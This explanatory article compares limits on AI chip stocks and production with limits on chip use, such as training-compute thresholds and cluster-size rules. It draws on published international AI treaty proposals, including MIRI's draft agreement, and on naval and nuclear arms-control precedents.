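# Limiting chip stocks versus limiting chip use in international AI agreements

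## What would a chip cap and a use limit each restrict?

In international AI agreements, states accept shared limits on how they develop or use artificial intelligence. No treaty yet restrains frontier systems, the most capable of their day, but researchers worried about catastrophic risks have drafted several. These drafts rely largely on controlling computing hardware, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes in its comparison of eight proposals.

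Negotiators have to decide early what the agreement will limit. Suppose the United States and China each want assurance that the other is not building a far more powerful AI system. A chip cap would forbid either country to hold more than a certain number of AI chips. Inspectors could check this by counting chips, but a country with enough chips to run AI services for its population may also have enough to build a new frontier system. A use limit would forbid certain computations without capping the number of chips. It would restrict the activity that worries both countries, but inspectors would have to find out what the chips are computing.

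### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images; others are circuits customised for particular algorithms. The common standard of comparison is the H100, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory that uses up to 700 watts, according to its maker, NVIDIA. Since chips differ in speed, treaty drafters count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. The unit also helps because AI chips are hard to define. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft is based on the combined computing power of a group of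 chips rather than on how each chip is labelled.

Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which are industrial buildings with their own cooling, networking and heavy power supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Such buildings can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. The sums have grown since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts companies' announced data-centre investments at hundreds of billions of dollars.

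Training is one of the two broad kinds of AI work that data centres do. It produces a model by adjusting the very large set of numbers that make it up, called parameters, until the model performs well. Pre-training comes first and gives the model general knowledge from a large and varied body of data. Post-training then refines the model, for example by training it further on specialised data or by rewarding good answers. Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international report.

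Inference means running a trained model, either to serve users or for the developer's own work. A single request takes very little computing power next to a training run, but a popular service answers so many requests that its total can exceed the training computation by several orders of magnitude, as the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. Sastry and colleagues collected company estimates of inference's share. Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021 to inference, and NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud business gave figures of 80 to 90%. These estimates predate today's chatbots and are only a rough guide. Developers now also widely spend more computation on each answer to improve it, which further raises demand for inference.

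A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance relates to speed. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an estimate from the International AI Safety Report cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

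### What an agreement can limit

Published proposals and related research suggest six main candidates.

| What the agreement limits | Unit | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| A state's total holding of AI chips | Chips or H100-equivalents | Stock limit (stock cap) |
| New chips made in a year | Chips or H100-equivalents per year | Stock limit (production cap) |
| Size of a single cluster of connected chips | H100-equivalents per cluster | Between stock and use |
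| Computation in one training run | Total FLOP | Use limit (training threshold) |
| Share of computing power spent on a purpose | Per cent | Use limit (compute-share cap) |
| Kinds of research | Description of topic or method | Use limit in part |

A stock cap limits the chips, or the total computing power, that a state may hold. A production cap slows the growth of that stock but does not affect existing chips. Neither restricts what chips are used for, so a state that respects its cap may still devote every chip it owns to a single training run. Production caps are rare in the literature. Koopmanschap and Barten found them in two of the eight proposals they reviewed, whereas seven would keep a registry of where chips are. A registry does not itself limit the number of chips, and it is as useful for a use limit as for a cap, because inspectors must be able to find chips to monitor their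 use.

Use limits restrict what chips may compute, regardless of how many chips there are. The most familiar is the training threshold, which forbids or regulates training runs above a stated number of FLOP. Drafters would prefer to regulate what a model can do, but they use computation as a stand-in because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate computation in advance, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Estimates of training computation usually cover only the final pre-training run. If a threshold used that narrow definition, a developer could stay under it in pre-training and do much of the remaining work outside it. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and propose a separate, lower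 ceiling for post-training.

A compute-share cap limits the percentage of a developer's computing power that may go to making models more capable. It requires a record of what the computing power is used for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists categories such a record might use: the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (such as AI agents that write the company's own code) and external deployment to customers. The paper rates collecting these data as moderately to highly feasible, because companies already track computing use closely to control costs. Deciding which category a job belongs in is harder.

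The idea behind such a cap has gained support as AI systems take over more of AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI development. A report that year from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, interpreted pacing as shifting computing power and staff away from the riskiest automated research and towards customers, new applications or safety work. IFP discussed incentives for developers to make this shift once they cross a risk threshold but did not propose a fixed percentage, and a treaty would need a firmer rule.

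Limits on kinds of research go further, and only part of what they cover happens on chips. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, so an agreement that restrains only computing power leaves the other two free to advance. Much of this research needs little hardware. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity, far too little for a national chip cap to restrict. But ideas that work in small experiments often work less well at larger scale, so researchers trying to advance frontier AI still need bigger and more visible machines to test them. A research ban is a use limit when it forbids experiments on chips, but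 a ban on publications or theoretical work limits people instead, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and code reviews.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, states could verify both the total number of chips in use and whether a system operates in a particular field, such as healthcare, finance or the military. A limit by field would be another kind of use limit, closer to a rule on deployment than on development.

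The cluster limit is harder to classify. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if fast network links join them, or if they work on a job together. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would therefore exceed the limit, and the owner would have to keep them in a declared facility open to monitoring. An inspector applies this rule by counting hardware, as with a stock cap, but the rule alone doesn't cap national holdings, since a state could own a million chips in separate sets of 16. It restricts how many chips can work together unmonitored, in order to make a forbidden computation impractically slow. The exact number is a matter of judgement. The website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on superintelligence, has a version of the same treaty with a note that 16 is twice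 the limit the book described as clearly safe.

### From a number of chips to a training run

A short formula connects the stock of chips to the use that a state can make of them:

training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that they achieve in practice. It falls below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

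Chips work faster but less precisely when they store each number in fewer bits. NVIDIA lists 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) for the H100 at 8-bit precision. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains that this figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the arithmetic. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, at 1,979 teraFLOPS, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Scher and colleagues apply the formula to the largest cluster that their draft would leave unmonitored. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation complete about 1.6 × 10^16 operations each second. At that rate, they take about 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft begins monitoring training runs, and about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where its prohibition begins. An owner of sixteen undeclared chips could therefore reach the monitored range in about a week, but few would attempt a prohibited run because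 it would occupy the chips for so long. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 16-bit precision, where the H100 runs at half the speed, both times double.

The result is very different for a large data centre. On the same assumptions, the 20,000 H100s in the example from Sastry and colleagues would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours and 10^26 FLOP in a little over eight weeks. An operator who normally uses such a data centre to serve customers could, in principle, switch it to a frontier-scale training run and finish within three months.

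Each kind of limit restricts a different part of the formula. A cap on the number of chips limits only the first term, so a state could still gain computing power by replacing old chips with faster ones. A cap in H100-equivalents limits the number of chips and their speed together, but not the length of a run. A training threshold limits the result on the left-hand side for each run, whether the developer uses many chips for an hour or a few for a year. It doesn't limit how many permitted runs a developer may carry out. The cluster limit restricts the speed of any single unmonitored machine, which makes large runs slow. This works only while a run has to stay on one machine. If developers learned to spread training efficiently over many small, distant clusters, the two-year figure would no longer apply. Scher therefore names decentralised training methods as research that an agreement might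 prohibit. The formula also measures operations rather than capabilities, so any fixed limit of these kinds becomes less effective as algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP.

### Counting chips or watching their use

The classic argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from a February 2024 paper by Sastry and 18 co-authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. They argued that computing power is detectable because large-scale AI needs big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. They also noted that very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm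 TSMC fabricates the large majority, and it depends on lithography machines built by the Dutch firm ASML. The UN Scientific Advisory Board repeated much of this reasoning in 2025. These are all properties of chips as physical goods, so they favour limiting the chips themselves. An inspector can count chips without reading anyone's code or data. The argument is weaker for small sites than for large ones, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a state might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant.

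A chip cap, however, restricts harmless work as well as dangerous work, because both use the same chips. NVIDIA markets the H100 for training and running models, and for tasks such as aligning DNA sequences. Even a complete list of a country's data centres would not show which models they train or run, as Sastry and colleagues pointed out. A cap therefore restricts hospitals and software firms along with the project that the other side fears. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, see this problem already in US export controls on high-end chips, which affect benign uses in more than a dozen countries as well as the military uses that they target. They suggest that if the United States could check how buyers used exported chips, it might meet the same security aims without country-wide bans, and American companies could sell more. Checking that chips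 compute what their operator declares, or workload verification, is harder than counting them, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical methods for it until substantial further research is done. Inspectors would also still need to count chips, because they could confirm every declared use of every declared chip and still miss a forbidden training run on hidden capacity, the chips that a state or company holds but has not declared.

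## What do published treaty proposals limit?

Most published proposals would limit the training of new AI systems and track chips so that inspectors can enforce that limit. Very few would limit the supply of chips, and the drafts that come closest to finished treaties do not cap how many a country may hold. Most of the proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely.

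### Thresholds on training

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would cap the computation used to train AI systems, while letting states own any number of chips. The draft would forbid AI systems developed with more than 10^24 FLOP and require states to regulate those above 10^21 FLOP, for example through risk assessments and outside audits. States would also report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, so that inspectors could check how those chips were used and look for secret sites.

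Besides banning training, Miotti's treaty would require states to prohibit anyone, including their own armed forces, from possessing or using a system above the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Read literally, Miotti's text would outlaw all of them, even for someone who only runs a downloaded copy. The parties would review the threshold every year and expect to lower it as algorithms improved. An international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

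Miotti is also the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would require developers to get a licence above 10^25 FLOP, and its prohibition starts at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the treaty's. The "Miotti" column in Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold table refers to this plan, not the treaty.

The same column has two limits on speed: a licence requirement above 10^17 FLOP/s and a prohibition above 10^19. At 16-bit precision, these figures correspond to about 100 and 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify whether the limits apply to a data centre or to an AI system. The limits can hardly be national ceilings, since the world already has about 20 million frontier AI chips. If the upper limit applies to the machine used for training, it reinforces the training threshold. A machine running at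 10^19 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach 10^27 FLOP, and other countries would have that time to notice a forbidden run and respond.

*A Narrow Path* also has a rule against AIs improving other AIs, which limits a purpose instead of a quantity. When readers of an online summary objected that the rule was too onerous, the authors replied that it covered only "found systems", which developers produce through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. One reader pointed out that this describes nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT. The exchange shows how hard it is to word a purpose-based limit so that it covers only the dangerous cases.

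Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes the same training limit of 10^27 FLOP but a different kind of speed limit, which applies to inference. Aguirre divides the computation that goes into a system's next output by the time between outputs. For a neural network running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster that runs it. His example limit is 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. The limit applies to each AI system rather than to a building or country, so a company could run several systems in one large data centre, each below the limit. Inspectors would have to decide when many cooperating copies of a model amount to a single system. Koopmanschap and Barten also list lower limits, at 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s, above which Aguirre would require a licence.

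Aguirre also argues in *Keep the Future Human* that bans on development have to be international, because a developer can generally escape a local ban by moving.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a "conditional" treaty in which a developer who passes a training threshold comes under rigorous oversight. The paper's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, describes mandatory audits of models and of information security. The treaty would measure the same thing as Miotti's, but a developer above the threshold could legally continue if the auditors were satisfied.

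### Limits on the supply of chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest towards limiting the chips themselves. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs by cutting off computing power. Under one of these controls, countries or blocs such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would agree on production quotas for high-performance AI chips and divide them among their manufacturers. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce more than a set amount. One model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual production quotas for controlled substances according to expected legitimate demand. Another is OPEC, whose members coordinate their oil output.

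Governments could adjust the quotas as risks, demand or existing stockpiles changed. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't propose a number. The quotas would apply where chips are made, not where they end up, so Taiwan's quota would do little to limit how many chips Taiwan itself could keep. Under a second control, which comes closer to limiting what each country holds, exporting countries would classify buyers and set quotas on how many chips each could purchase.

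If governments applied both controls strictly, they could limit how fast any country's stock of chips grew, but they would still need another rule for the chips that countries already own. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose technical controls for these chips, including offline licensing, which gives each chip a budget of operations. When a chip has used up its budget, it stops or slows down, and its owner has to apply for a new licence. This would let an authority limit the total work that a country's chips perform without removing any of them.

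Al Ramiah and colleagues expect these controls to fail if governments adopt only some of them. A developer could evade a limit on operations by splitting a large training run into smaller ones, so governments would also have to track who holds chips and how they use them. Without legal authority to enforce the rules, governments could detect violations through tracking but could not stop them.

Controls on access to chips have precedents. In January 2025 the US government issued a framework that capped exports of computing power to most countries, but later withdrew it. The importing countries had not agreed to this limit. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores four kinds of institution that control over computing power could support, including a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the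 NPT, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. An agreement on that model mainly limits who may receive a technology and sets no cap for members that already have it.

### The MIRI agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed draft agreement. MIRI is a US non-profit that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would register chips, inspect sites and update definitions. The draft's limits depend on one another, and the first applies to training.

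**Article IV: training.** The draft sorts training runs into three bands. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report the run before it starts and provide the code, access to the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site, check that the code uses only approved techniques, and approve the run in writing. The technical body may ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run if it finds worrying capabilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft forbids training, but the technical body can make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

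Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling, at 10^23 FLOP. Many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement would still be available because their developers had released them openly. Scher and colleagues think states could not stop people from using these models but could stop them from making large modifications. Unlike Miotti, they would therefore let people keep running old models, however large.

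The two drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so developers, who often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, might argue that their operations don't count. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by using the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the forbidden band starts as low as 10^24 FLOP. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, so MIRI chose a threshold below what frontier models used at the time. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal. A training run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would also bind many start-ups and research groups that have never worked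 at the frontier. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to build a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. The threshold could be changed later, and in an emergency the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days. Keeping it lower after that would require the Executive Council's agreement.

**Article V** covers existing chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared site. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab owns. Countries would submit a register with the location, type and quantity of the chips and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, they would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors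 certified their destruction.

The article changes where chips are and who can see them, but it doesn't reduce their number. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller sets of chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a country's chips were spread over too many sites to monitor, the technical body could ask it to consolidate them further.

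Scher and colleagues propose gathering chips in this way because it makes them easier for inspectors to monitor and for other countries to disable if their owner breaks the agreement. They consider this the only feasible option at present short of destroying the world's existing chips, because today's chips lack the security features needed for reliable remote monitoring.

**Article VI** covers new AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and production would have to stop where they couldn't. Countries in the agreement could normally buy chips from one another, but sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Chipmaking equipment would face stricter rules. Chips last only a few years, but a factory can supply a country for much longer, and Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

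The draft's only cap on a quantity of chips is in the article's last paragraph, which lets the Executive Council "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". Such limits would leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but prevent a build-up that a country could exploit after withdrawing. Since the council decides by consensus, both the United States and China would have to agree before any limit applied.

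Over time, a production cap of this kind would also limit the world's stock of chips. If factories made one million chips a year and each lasted four years, the stock would settle at about four million. But the cap would not limit how many of those chips the United States or China could hold.

Each of these rules covers a gap in the others. Inspectors use the register to see which chips to watch, and production tracking keeps it up to date. Neither would stop a country from using its declared chips for a forbidden training run, so Article VII adds continuous checks on use, through methods such as on-site inspectors and power measurements. A research ban is meant to prevent better algorithms from making small training runs dangerous.

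### Why the MIRI agreement lets chips exist

Scher and colleagues see two main ways to prevent large-scale training, and they are unusually explicit about choosing between them. They chose to let people keep the necessary chips and monitor how the chips are used, rather than make sure that nobody has them.

The drafters would allow supervised use of AI chips mainly because the chips are useful. Companies could keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, and factories could keep making chips for permitted work. The drafters compare this to the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which countries without nuclear weapons may keep reactors and nuclear material if inspectors can confirm that the use is peaceful. They also expect this approach to attract members, since countries in the agreement could buy, make and use AI chips under supervision, while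 those outside would have trouble getting them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that as long as chips exist, a country that decides to break the agreement could move quickly. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties dismantled both the chips and the factories. They still judge that the extra time isn't clearly worth losing all AI chips, because they believe inspectors can track chips and verify their use. They describe their proposal as an attempt to balance political viability against effectiveness and concede that they may not have found the best balance.

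Their choice therefore assumes that monitoring works well enough and that running existing models is fairly safe, and either judgement could change. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing AI systems were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building a superintelligence. If so, inspectors could concentrate on whether chips were training a new model, which is much easier to check than whether a finished model is doing dangerous research. That view of existing systems predates much of the growth in automated AI research that led frontier-company employees to call for pacing tools in 2026.

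If monitoring fails, the draft returns to controlling hardware. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could ban the production of new chips if tracking them proved infeasible. MIRI adds that a country that broke the rules might have to give up AI hardware, and that a country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

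### The limits side by side

The table covers the proposals for which Koopmanschap and Barten list thresholds, along with Miotti's separate treaty.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limit on speed or cluster size | Limit on chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 (Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify facility or system) | None listed |
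| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20, per AI system | None listed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, given as an example | None listed | 10^20 FLOP/s per cluster, given as an example | Quotas by country or bloc, no figure |
| MIRI agreement | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared sites | Optional, no figure |

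The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten list the proposal as prohibiting training above 10^25 FLOP. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues' own discussion of thresholds describes 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing it triggers closer scrutiny. Raymond Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the stricter reading may reflect what the team intended.

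The effect of a training limit also depends on where the threshold is set. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP would slow the race among developers but let them continue to scale up for a while, whereas a ban above 10^24 FLOP would stop it by forbidding them to train anything like their current models again.

Speed limits vary even more, partly because they apply to different things. The MIRI agreement would let a company keep a cluster faster than about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s if it accepts monitoring. Aguirre would forbid any system to run faster than his upper limit, which is some 6,000 times higher.

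### How the authors rank the two kinds of limit

None of the proposals in the table sets a numerical limit on the chips or total computing power that a state may hold. The two drafted as treaties, article by article, require states to report large holdings but not to reduce them. In a wider comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the hardware restrictions in eight proposals into five groups, none of which covers national ceilings: production caps, three kinds of export control, and limits on cloud access for countries outside an agreement.

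The paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues and the MIRI agreement are the only two of the eight proposals with production caps. Four of the eight are verification studies that leave the thresholds open, so their lack of a production cap is weak evidence of what their authors would prefer to limit. The other four all specify a figure for training. Two of them also cap production, but neither gives a number for the cap, and one of the caps is an option that the United States or China could block.

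Far more of the proposals would track chips than limit them. Koopmanschap and Barten count only one proposal without a chip registry, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and even that paper describes a central database of where chips are used and who owns them. In these proposals, knowing the stock is evidently essential and limiting it is optional. The MIRI agreement includes a production limit as a safeguard in case a country leaves.

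The authors rank the limits this way because they want to prevent a new and more dangerous AI system, and they regard most of what chips do today as harmless or useful. A training threshold restricts the development of such a system without restricting other chip uses. A government might instead fear the military or economic advantage a rival could gain by running millions of copies of existing models. A training threshold would do little to address that fear, so the government might care more about the size of the rival's chip stock.

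The agreement among the proposals is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors belong to a small community concerned about catastrophic risk and build on one another's work. Some contributed to several of the papers.

The published proposals also contain no detailed argument against national ceilings on chip stocks. Scher and colleagues compare monitoring with a world that has no AI chips, which they reject because it would sacrifice every benefit of the hardware. A ceiling would be less drastic, since two countries could each keep enough chips to serve their populations and agree not to build more, with or without monitoring of their use. Scher and colleagues' reasons for allowing chips to exist don't settle how many there should be, or whether the United States and China should each accept a maximum.

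## What happened when earlier agreements capped numbers?

Published AI proposals say little about national ceilings on chips, but governments have tried to cap things they could count. Five naval powers capped battleships in 1922, the United States and the Soviet Union froze missile launchers in 1972, and the US government tried to cap other countries' AI chips in 2025. A common worry is that such caps, while easy to check, push competition into whatever they don't count.

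### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building large new battleships. At a conference in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. A new warship other than an aircraft carrier counted as a capital ship if it weighed more than 10,000 tons without fuel or carried guns larger than 8 inches.

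| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling on capital ships (tons) | Ceiling on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ceilings on capital ships set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with France and Italy at about 1.67 each. Japan's planners had calculated that they needed 70% of the strength of the American or British fleet to win in the western Pacific. Japan accepted 60% in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of that region, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018). The National WWII Museum notes in *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* that Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the deal would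 shrink an American fleet that threatened Japan's interests.

The delegates even argued over individual ships. The first American proposal would have required Japan to scrap the battleship Mutsu, which had entered service a few weeks earlier and which schoolchildren had helped to pay for. Japan kept it, and in exchange the United States could finish two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones.

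The treaty named every capital ship each country could keep. Navies had six months to make the rest unfit for war, partly by removing their guns and ammunition, and 18 months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years. After that, a country could replace ships once they were 20 years old, but it had to tell the other countries when it began and how large the new ship would be.

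The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Counting battleships hardly required them, because a navy could not hide a 30,000-ton ship that took years to build. Weight was harder to check, and Japan and Italy later built cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit while declaring that the ships met it.

The treaty's largest gap was that it did not limit the number of cruisers a country could build. It only limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. In the following years, all five navies built cruisers close to both limits, and this size became standard. The rules on aircraft carriers also had exceptions. Each country could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons from hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped, and the United States and Japan both did so. The treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards the ceiling, and Japan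 designed the carrier Ryūjō to qualify for this exemption.

In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan extended national ceilings to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They divided cruisers into two groups by gun size and redefined carriers to include ships of any displacement. France and Italy did not accept the new ceilings, but all five countries agreed not to start replacement battleships before the end of 1936, under Article 1 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps). In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the Washington limits and most of the London limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

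The naval record supports the claim about competition in uncounted weapons, but it doesn't show that the cap was worthless. A cruiser cost much less than a battleship and could not normally fight one, so some of the rivalry moved into a weaker weapon. But by the Second World War, carriers mattered more than the battleships that negotiators had worked to count.

### From missile launchers to warheads

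The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement on offensive weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972. Its text, *SALT I* (1972), barred both countries from starting to build more fixed, land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). This froze the United States at 1,054 missile silos and the Soviet Union at 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. A country could add launch tubes on submarines if it gave up older launchers. The United States could go from 656 tubes to 710 by replacing 54 old ICBM launchers.

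Launchers were a convenient unit to limit because satellites could photograph silos. The two countries relied on satellites instead of inspectors and promised not to interfere with each other's checks, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains. The US delegation wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they would have been much harder to count, but the Soviet Union argued that a freeze shouldn't cover weapons that neither side had. The agreement left mobile ICBMs out, and the United States declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's aims, according to an official account reproduced by The Aerospace Corporation (2021).

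The agreement also did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile send several warheads to different targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a US briefing paper from the month of the signing, projected that MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on the American Minuteman force from about 1,100 to 2,100. It also stated that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers anyway.

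The United States had successfully tested MIRVs in the year before the talks opened, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, so the freeze did not push it into developing them. The negotiators left MIRVs unrestricted, and both countries stopped adding silos but kept adding warheads. By the time they negotiated START I, the Soviet Union had 308 heavy missiles with 3,080 warheads, ten per missile, according to a summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

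Negotiators changed the counting rule in two steps. The first came in 1974 at Vladivostok, where the US and Soviet leaders agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be systems with MIRVs (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*). This restricted how many missiles could carry several warheads, but a missile with ten warheads still counted the same as a missile with three.

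The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, finally counted warheads. A treaty text from the Federation of American Scientists gives its main limits for each side:

- 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, including 154 heavy ICBMs;
- 6,000 warheads on those missiles and bombers;
- 4,900 warheads on missiles alone.

START I also capped throw-weight, the total load a country's missiles could carry, at 3,600 metric tons. The cap made it harder to add warheads later.

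Inspectors could not look inside every missile, so the treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type. For existing types, the two countries wrote the number into an agreed database, as the US Department of State's *START Treaty* sets out. For a new type, the number was the most re-entry vehicles that the missile had carried in a flight test. The text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty* also has a minimum for certain new missiles, including those with a single warhead:

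minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested, rounded down

Suppose a country tests a new missile with one 300-kilogram warhead, but the missile could carry 2,500 kilograms. Forty per cent of its throw-weight is 1,000 kilograms, enough for 3.3 such warheads, so the missile counts as having three. The formula discouraged countries from testing a large missile with one warhead and then adding more in secret.

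Checking these numbers required far more access than in 1972. The two countries exchanged data on all their missiles, bombers and related facilities every six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. Inspectors could visit at short notice, and the United States monitored mobile ICBM production, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The countries also agreed not to encrypt the radio signals that missiles send during test flights. These signals help the other side judge what a missile can carry.

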